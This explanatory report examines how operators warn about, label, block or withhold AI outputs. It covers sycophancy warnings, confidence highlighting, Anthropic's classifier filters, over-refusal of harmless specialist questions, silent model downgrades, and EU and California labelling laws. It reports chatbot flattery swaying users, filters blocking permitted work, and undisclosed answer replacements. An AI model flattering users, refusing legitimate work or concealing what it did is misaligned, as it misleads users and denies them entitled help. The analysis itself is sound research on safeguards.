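| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
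| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain notice had no statistically significant effect on any measure. Both explicit warnings significantly lowered the first four ratings but did not significantly change the last two.

The evidence that the warnings had no influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. The impact warning met this test for willingness to repair the conflict, as the interval included improvements of at most 0.09. But neither explicit warning met it for the belief that one was in the right, as the intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The estimated changes in that belief are also close in size to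 the significant fall in perceived objectivity. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect that the experiment could not confirm.

The experiment also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so it does not show how much influence there was for the warnings to remove. Earlier studies had found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts.

### Three possible explanations

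Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood and cared for. This fits their finding that no banner significantly changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere.

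People may also have failed to apply the warning to themselves. They may accept that a chatbot misleads others but believe that it agreed with them in their own dispute because they were right, and a general banner gives them no reason to think otherwise.

The third explanation is that a warning could make people feel they understand how the system works, and so more willing to rely on it. The experiment did not test any of the three directly. A banner that identified a specific reply as one-sided would be a useful test of the second explanation.

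### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Trials of general notices about errors have produced similarly weak results, even though a factual error might be easier to discount than flattery. Users can check a fact, and they often have less personal interest in the answer.

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the feedback carried a prominent version of ChatGPT's usual notice, and 15.3% of the time when it did not. The confidence interval is wide: with the notice, the odds of changing could be anywhere from about half to more than double the odds without it. Students took little of the advice even without the notice, so it could not have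 reduced their reliance by much. Because the researchers made every case ambiguous, the trial could not measure whether the notice helped students reject wrong answers.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write a misleading, one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 people, the article shifted readers' views towards the theory. The usual ChatGPT notice, placed after the article, did not significantly reduce this shift or readers' general trust in AI.

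Before the article, some readers instead saw a longer passage explaining why AI systems invent facts and repeat human biases. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as before. People in the sycophancy experiment also became more wary of the source without clearly becoming less open to its influence. The researchers suggest that readers may not have known enough economics to spot the article's flaws.

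In July 2026, TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* reported that warnings may be a weak safeguard for chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. The story was based on a review of earlier research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. The review relies partly on the trials by Kiyak and Spearing and their colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results.

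The review's main contribution is to distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When a notice fails, researchers therefore rarely know whether people ignored it, decided not to check, or checked and missed the error. These failures need different remedies. A more visible notice might help people who overlooked the first one, but not those who checked and missed the error.

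### A notice on every answer or a label on a flagged one

A standing notice gives users no information about which answer is wrong. In the worked example near the start of this report, 200 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. Labelling only the flagged outputs has a precision of 27%, compared with 2% for a notice on every output, which in effect flags them all.

If the notice worked as well as the label, it would prevent 30% of the harm and destroy 5% of the value of good answers. That would prevent 60 harms, six more than the label, because the notice would also cover the outputs that the flagger missed. But the lost value would equal that of 490 good answers, spread thinly over all users, compared with 24.5 for the label. The notice would be worthwhile only if a bad output did more than about eight times as much harm as a good one did good, whereas the threshold for the label is a little under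 half as much.

People are unlikely to take a notice very seriously if it appears on every answer. If 98% of answers are fine, ignoring the notice saves time and is usually harmless. The notice then does little harm but also prevents little, which is roughly what the trials found.

Fact-check labels reduce belief in false posts by about a quarter, but operators cannot assume that a chatbot banner will work as well. A banner mentions only that errors are possible, whereas a fact-check label reports that someone has checked a particular claim and found it false. Ibrahim and colleagues point out a further difference with sycophancy, which concerns the user's view of themselves and not a claim about the outside world. A fact-checker cannot look up, for example, whether a user was right to leave a friend out of a party.

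### Warnings on particular answers

In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, with 620 people, the article on trickle-down economics included invented experts and statistics. Some readers then saw a 77-word correction that reported that fact-checkers had found several of the arguments misleading and summarized criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. When readers also saw the general explanation of AI's faults before the article, their views did not differ detectably from those of people who had not read the misleading arguments.

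This result favours specific warnings, but not decisively. The correction did not do significantly better than the general explanation alone, and the researchers did not test the short ChatGPT notice on this version of the article. The correction also gave readers arguments against the theory, which automatic flags usually do not.

A bare confidence label has much less effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw source icons or a sign of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the reply. The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was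 right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost the same amount, 3.77 against 3.62, so people could barely recognise errors, and the label influenced them about as much as the truth did. The label had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so a low-confidence label helps only if the flagger attaches it mainly to wrong ones.

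A high-confidence label carries a different risk, because users may misunderstand what it means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took confidence to mean how likely the answer was to be right, and others took it to mean how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer and saw no need to check it again.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

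An operator can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this with a standing notice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the advice to be wrong.

One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A fourth group received reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

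| Form of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a standing reminder | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

On the logic questions, the standing reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of following correct advice to following wrong advice (p = 0.04), but it did not significantly raise final accuracy. It also did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The study made several comparisons with only about 100 people in each group, so the one favourable result could be due to chance. Participants also answered each question before seeing the advice, which many chatbot users do not do. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore such a reminder over time.

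Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice by about a third, from 56% to 38%, and on correct advice by about a fifth, though the second drop could be due to chance. If it is real, the worked example's assumed 5% loss in a good answer's value is too low for this kind of warning. People also found the highlighted advice less accurate and helpful. The highlights may have misled them, because a model can be unsure which word to use while being right about the fact.

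Other studies mark passages by their estimated accuracy. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred answers with every phrase colour-coded and found them easier to check than plain ones. They also trusted these answers more, which is an improvement only if the answers are accurate. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested four approaches with 148 people, which were highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer, highlighting the reliable parts, removing the doubtful parts, and making the doubtful parts vaguer. Removing doubtful parts or making them vaguer led to higher trust than either kind of highlighting, without lowering the perceived quality of the answers. A company that wants users to trust its chatbot therefore has a reason to hide doubtful passages, even where highlighting them would help users find an error.

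Highlighting also has a version of the implied truth effect. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain passages, warns that users may reasonably assume that someone has checked the rest of the answer. Methods that look for inconsistency are weakest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because the claim appears certain. These methods may therefore leave the most confident errors unmarked.

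*HoT* (2025), which studies highlighting the facts that support an answer, raises the concern that these highlights may also fool users into accepting wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had another model rate each highlight. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in correct ones, but still rated 73% of the highlights in wrong answers as high-confidence.

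### Disclosure laws for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires notices on *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), all platforms must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

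According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors, and the bill lost some support because of these and other changes. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a New York bill, S9051B, which would restrict features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors.

The plain banner in the sycophancy experiment closely resembles California's basic disclosure, but its failure does not show that the law is useless. The participants probably knew they were talking to an AI, while the law is partly for people who don't. They were also volunteers in a single short conversation, not teenagers talking to a companion chatbot for hours. Still, the result suggests that learning a chatbot is AI will not protect users from its flattery.

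### The case for weak notices

A notice can be worthwhile even if it does not change what people do, because users have an interest in knowing what kind of system they are using and often cannot tell for themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 17 of 24 novices solving problems with a chatbot did not notice that it was sycophantic. The explicit warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again, so such warnings might reduce exposure to flattery even if they do not weaken its effect within a conversation.

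Notices also take users little time. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people spent little extra time on advice with a reminder, but significantly longer on advice with highlights. Even so, companies have been dropping some warnings. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study in which only about 1% of AI outputs in 2025 included a warning that the system was not qualified to give medical guidance. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a warning, so this figure may understate how often the models urged caution. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says that removing the warnings makes people worry less about false advice and use the chatbots more.

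But reminders may have other drawbacks. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argued in an interview with Kokal (2026) that reminding users that they are not talking to a human could worsen loneliness or depression. It might also encourage them to share secrets that the law would protect if they told them to a doctor or lawyer. These arguments are reasons to test the reminders, but they don't establish that the reminders cause harm.

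Ibrahim and colleagues are more concerned about false reassurance. A user who has read a warning may feel protected, and a company or regulator may treat the problem as solved, while the chatbot still influences people much as before. The worry about users has some anecdotal support. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) quotes one of 52 survey respondents, who became more confident in an AI because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. The survey is too small to show how common this reaction is.

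Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing warnings before relying on them and also improving the chatbot's behaviour. For example, a chatbot could present the other person's side of a conflict, or ask questions before giving an opinion. Their experiment did not test these changes.

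## AI answers withdrawn or blocked

The chatbot banners in the last section left every answer on the screen. Companies have also withheld answers that an AI wrote or would have written, either by switching off a whole category or by running a filter that judges each case. A filter may react to the user's question as well as to the answer. Apple promised clearer labels for its AI summaries of news notifications and then switched the summaries off. Google removed AI summaries from a few health searches. Filters on chatbots now refuse very few ordinary requests, but some have blocked a large share of harmless questions in advanced biology and chemistry.

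### Apple's news summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple's devices, can summarize several notifications from one app in one sentence. In December 2024, the week the features reached the UK, one summary made it appear that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC complained to Apple. False headlines appeared beside the BBC's logo, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*, so readers had good reason to believe them. ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* describes another summary that attached Rafael Nadal's name to a story about a different tennis player. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked Apple to remove the feature.

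Apple first chose to label the summaries. In a statement quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*, it described the features as unfinished and promised an update within weeks to "further clarify" when the text was an AI summary. As with a standing notice on a chatbot, readers cannot tell from such a label which summaries are false. Many people also read notifications at a glance and never open the story.

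In January 2025 Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that AI notification summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable" in the latest test versions of its software, and that improved summaries would come in a future update. Other kinds of app kept their summaries (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (Brome, 2025) reports that Apple put the text of these remaining summaries in italics, made it clearer that the feature was still in testing, and made it easier to turn off for a single app. Apple therefore relied on labels except where an error could spread false news under a publisher's name.

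### Google's health summaries

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that summaries about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A reader could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026).

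Google then removed the AI summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary any longer. Google told the Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals and that it works on broad improvements. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, Google also said that it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

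Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries for particular phrases, not for health searches as a whole. Slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still bring up a summary. Blocking a list of phrases rarely removes a good answer by mistake, but it protects only people who type those words. Apple's approach also covered errors that nobody had yet reported.

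### Withdrawing a category or judging each answer

An operator who withdraws a whole category of answers does not need a flagger and can act within days. This stops all the bad answers in the category, but users also lose the good ones.

In a hypothetical example, a company produces 1,000 news summaries, 50 of them false, and a checker flags 40 of the false ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Blocking only the flagged summaries is worthwhile if a false summary does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a sound one does good. Withdrawing the rest as well stops the other ten false summaries but also removes 855 sound ones, so going this far is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 86 times the good.

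A ratio of 86 may be realistic for news summaries. Without the summary, a phone's owner still sees the publisher's own headlines and loses perhaps a few seconds. Someone who searches for liver test ranges still gets a page of links. The value of a good summary (B in the earlier formulas) is therefore small, while a false report about a named person under a broadcaster's logo can do a lot of damage. The result would differ for the parent in the pharmacy example, who may have no other help late at night.

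Withdrawal also makes more sense when no good checker exists. The liver summaries failed because they left out facts about the patient, and automatic checkers have done poorly at spotting omissions in clinical notes. A checker that compared each range with a medical textbook might have approved them.

### How a filter judges an answer

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories, here harmful and acceptable text. It gives each text a score, and the operator chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reviews how large AI companies use classifiers to screen chatbot traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first wrote a constitution, a set of rules on what its filter should allow and forbid. It generated artificial examples from these rules and trained one classifier to check users' questions and another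 to check the model's replies.

Anthropic's reply classifier scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it, and stops the reply once the score crosses the threshold. OpenAI's moderation tool scores only complete replies. Scoring each token lets users read replies as they appear, but a filter cannot take back text already on the screen. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a dangerous reply as stopped if the filter flags it at any point, and acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

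Their paper describes a later Anthropic filter, which works in four steps:

1. While the model writes, a *probe* scores each token for signs of harm. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's own internal calculations, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. The system averages the recent scores, which prevents one odd word from stopping a harmless reply.
3. If the average passes a first threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, including the user's question.
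4. The system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe, and stops the reply if the result passes a second threshold.

The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm only triggers a second check. In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, which cleared about 99% of what it received. The system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic. The classifier does the job of a human reviewer faster than a person could, though it can miss the same things the probe misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two ordinary classifiers did, which is why combining them helped.

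OpenAI also uses fast classifiers to decide what a slower, more careful model should examine. *Exstill* notes that this slower check sometimes runs alongside the chatbot to avoid delays. A user may then receive an answer before the check finishes.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions about biology, 100 of which would lead to a dangerous answer. A filter scores each answer from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. The figures below are invented, but any filter that makes mistakes behaves similarly.

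| Threshold | Dangerous answers blocked | Dangerous answers missed | Harmless answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 200 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 2,000 | 4.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 25 more dangerous answers and 180 more harmless ones, or about seven harmless answers for each dangerous one. Lowering it further to 0.1 blocks another 13 dangerous answers and 1,800 harmless ones, or about 138 for each. The second reduction is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than about 138 times as much harm as a harmless one does good.

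To reduce both kinds of error at once, the operator needs a classifier that separates dangerous answers from harmless ones more accurately.

### How often filters refuse ordinary requests

In tests, Anthropic's 2025 filter cut the share of artificial attacks that got a harmful answer from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The later filter had a refusal rate of 0.05%. The paper's own comparison shows a smaller improvement than the more than sevenfold difference between those two refusal figures. The first row of this table shows a filter of the older design, which Cunningham and colleagues retested alongside three newer designs.

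| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third between the oldest and newest designs, and the two designs in between refused even fewer requests. The clearest gain is in cost. The last column is less certain because the testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious weaknesses in the four designs, and finding one more or one fewer would change the ranking of the newer designs.

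The 0.05% figure covers every request the filter flagged, including any that were dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals cannot be higher. The filter ran in the background without affecting users, so nobody had a chance to complain about a mistake.

Estimates of the added cost vary. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% of computing on one model's traffic. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that filters against biological weapons took close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Even 5% is cheap compared with human review, which would be impossible at this volume.

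### Higher refusal rates in specialist subjects

A filter that rarely blocks harmless questions overall can still block many in a small field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its first filter, reports that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. The paper suggests that the classifier was not capable enough in advanced chemistry to tell a difficult question from a dangerous one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, but they cost more to run, which is a good reason to use them only as a second check.

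Over-blocking rates are hard to interpret without the matching rate of missed harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three Claude models responded when asked to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, so Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences for little or no clear gain in safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences for being hazardous, but it also let every toxin through.

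### Handing the question to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal. It set the filters cautiously and estimated that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

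Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Building better filters would have taken weeks or months, and a very broad filter let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. Anthropic accepted many false positives because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

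The earlier formula for blocking needs two more variables to cover a replacement answer. Let v be the share of a good answer's value that the replacement keeps, and w the share of a bad answer's harm that remains. The net benefit per flagged item, compared with releasing the original answer, is then (1−w)·p·H − (1−v)·(1−p)·B. If the weaker model's answer keeps 80% of the value and 10% of the harm, the lowest threshold in the biology example becomes worthwhile at an H/B ratio of about 31, instead of 138 with blocking.

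A replacement can also be worse than a refusal because it lets some harm through. Under the same assumptions, blocking the items flagged at the lowest threshold is better than replacing them if a dangerous answer does more than about 163 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. For the most dangerous requests, the choice depends on whether w is close to zero, meaning that the weaker model is unable to help. Anthropic argues that its replacement lacks Fable 5's biological ability and cannot help a malicious user as much.

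#### Independent tests

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects outside tests of Fable 5. The evaluator Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

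Vals AI also scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The filter must therefore have refused at least 37% of these harmless questions, but users who received the replacement answers would have lost very little. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

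The replacement probably worsened results more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. But the diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder, so the weaker model may not explain the whole difference.

Developers who used Fable 5 in their own software, by contrast, received a refusal unless they chose to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The same filter can therefore remove almost none of an answer's value or all of it, depending on a setting that the end user may never see.

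#### Hidden replacements

At first, Anthropic did not tell users about every replacement. A 319-page safety document revealed that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but many AI researchers objected. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that everyone except the leading company should be able to use the best model for such work.

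*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within days and made these replacements visible. Developers would also receive a reason for each refusal. The restriction stayed in place. The company said it wanted to protect the lead of the United States and its allies in AI, and that its terms already forbade customers from building competing systems.

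The formula does not include the harm from hidden replacements. A researcher who does not know that an answer was replaced may conclude that the best model failed at the task, or may rely on an answer they would have checked if they had known its source. The operator also hears fewer complaints about false positives.

#### Narrowing the filter

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology filter for Fable 5. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, replacements related to biology fell by about 85%. Users could get Fable 5's own answers to more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but the filter still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

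Anthropic checked that the new filter would still generally react to dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Some of the improvement must have come from retraining the classifier on finer distinctions, and some may have come from accepting more risk. Without the miss rates before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

A company can also reduce false positives by narrowing its definition of a bad request. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets the model search for software flaws, though not write programs that exploit them.

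Filters can also vary by user. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers more permissive filters to professionals in the field. If a smaller share of their requests is dangerous, a larger share of the answers a strict filter blocks would be harmless for them than for the public, so a looser filter makes sense. The benefit depends on how well the program checks applicants, because an impostor would get the looser filter too.

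### Partial answers

If a filter can only stop text, the user gets only what has already appeared. In a *partial answer*, the model supplies the safe part of what the user wanted and leaves out the rest. Fable 5.1's rule on software flaws applies this approach to tasks, letting a developer find out where a program is weak without receiving a tool to attack it. The pharmacy's chatbot could similarly explain that the right dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, describe when a fever needs a doctor, and refer the user to the leaflet or the pharmacist for the dose itself.

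The formula for replacement answers also applies here, with v and w describing what the partial answer keeps. A partial answer is most useful where the danger lies in one detail, such as a dose or a recipe, and the general explanation is useful without it. It is less useful where the explanation itself is dangerous. It also requires the model to recognise the dangerous content and leave it out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could feed the classifier's scores into the model's writing process. The model might then steer a reply away from a harmful passage before the filter has to stop it.

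Users also need to know when an answer leaves something out. The summaries that Google removed were misleading because readers could not see that age and sex had been left out. The chatbot in the pharmacy example should say plainly that it has not given a dose. Otherwise, a parent may take the general advice to mean that any ordinary dose will do.

### Holding back a whole model

In November 2026 Anthropic applied a much broader restriction, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the models had not met the standards the company considered necessary. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes the pause as a hold on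 some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

In June, Anthropic made the opposite decision and released Fable 5 with a crude filter to avoid a delay. Holding back a model deprives users of its good answers in every field to prevent harm in a few. This is better than releasing the model behind a broad filter only if the harm that would still get through outweighs the value of all those answers. A more capable model's good answers are worth more, but its misuse can also do more damage. Users lose less while older models remain available, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did after their launch on 9 November.

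Amodei described the delays as costly, which is some evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously. But outsiders cannot judge whether the hold is too short or too long. Tech Trenches criticises the company's related delay in training its next model because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same objection applies to the hold on releases unless Anthropic publishes the rates of missed harm and over-blocking that its filters must meet.

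## Laws that require a label or a human reviewer

Apple, Google and Anthropic chose when to label, withdraw or block an AI answer, but in some fields part of that decision is now set by law. Since August 2026 the European Union has required publishers to label certain AI-written texts unless a person has reviewed them, and since 2025 California has reserved some health insurance decisions for clinicians. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review or limits how many items one person may approve. A required signature can involve very little review, as at the US insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly rejected claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each.

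### Label or review under Article 50

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, one of the disclosure rules in its Article 50 has required *deployers* to disclose that AI wrote or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, such as newspapers. They do not have to disclose this if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

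The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper story about a town council's decision, as well as a weather service's AI-written storm warning. It does not cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

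The duty to label a text depends on where it came from, not on whether a check finds anything wrong with it, so an accurate AI article needs the same label as a false one. *Label Me This* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Jones Walker, points out that such a label indicates how the content was made but not whether it is true. The label is therefore more like the standing notice on a chatbot than a fact-checker's warning on a particular post.

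### What counts as review

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. A spelling check, an automated review, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

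Whoever holds editorial responsibility must bear ultimate legal responsibility for publication. Under the guidelines, the publisher should also put that person's or organisation's name and contact details where readers can easily find them.

The paperwork is much lighter. The European Commission supports the rule with a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must write a policy that identifies who is responsible and describes the staff and steps for review. The code does not require them to document the review of individual texts. Publishers that have not signed must show compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information,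 according to the guidelines.

An authority investigating an article could therefore find a sound policy and a named editor, but no record that anyone had checked the article. This light approach is defensible because a log of every editorial decision would burden small newsrooms and might expose confidential sources. But it also makes real review hard to distinguish from a quick approval, which does not count as review under the guidelines.

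Some editors may also be unsure what the standard requires. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) describes the threshold as vague. In the article, the media researcher Krisztina Rozgonyi says that regular professional editing qualifies, but that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing.

### One council story, two routes

Suppose a local newspaper has a language model write a story from the minutes of a council meeting. The minutes record a vote to consult residents about closing the swimming pool, but the model writes that the council voted to close it.

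The newspaper could publish the draft with a label. Under the code, an "AI" icon near the headline would be enough if readers see it when they first see the text. The newspaper would then meet its duty under Article 50 without anyone checking the story, but its readers would believe that the pool is closing unless the icon prompted them to look at the minutes. Other laws, such as those on defamation, would still apply.

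The newspaper could instead have an editor compare the draft with the minutes, correct the vote and approve the story. The story can then appear without a label, because an editor has reviewed it and the company that owns the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. If the newspaper's software later has an AI shorten the article for its app, the newspaper must label or review the new version, because the editor approved the story before that change.

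In this example readers are better off with the review, because it removes the error. But an editor who only corrects the commas would also publish the story without a label, and the false vote would still be in it. That breaks the rule, yet readers would see an ordinary article with no icon, just as they would after a proper review.

### The incentive to claim a review

If publishers think labels drive readers away, the exception gives them a reason to review AI text properly, but also to claim they have when they haven't.

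There is some evidence that disclosure reduces trust, depending on the wording. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read political and lifestyle articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust scores and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosures. With one line, both were similar to the results with no disclosure, and readers chose to check an article's source more often. The law requires only a short disclosure, so a label may harm publishers less than they expect. However, a study of 40 people could easily miss a modest loss of trust.

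The detailed disclosures also stated that a human had reviewed the article, and trust still fell. A newspaper that carefully reviews its AI text and fully discloses how it does so may therefore be trusted less than one that discloses nothing.

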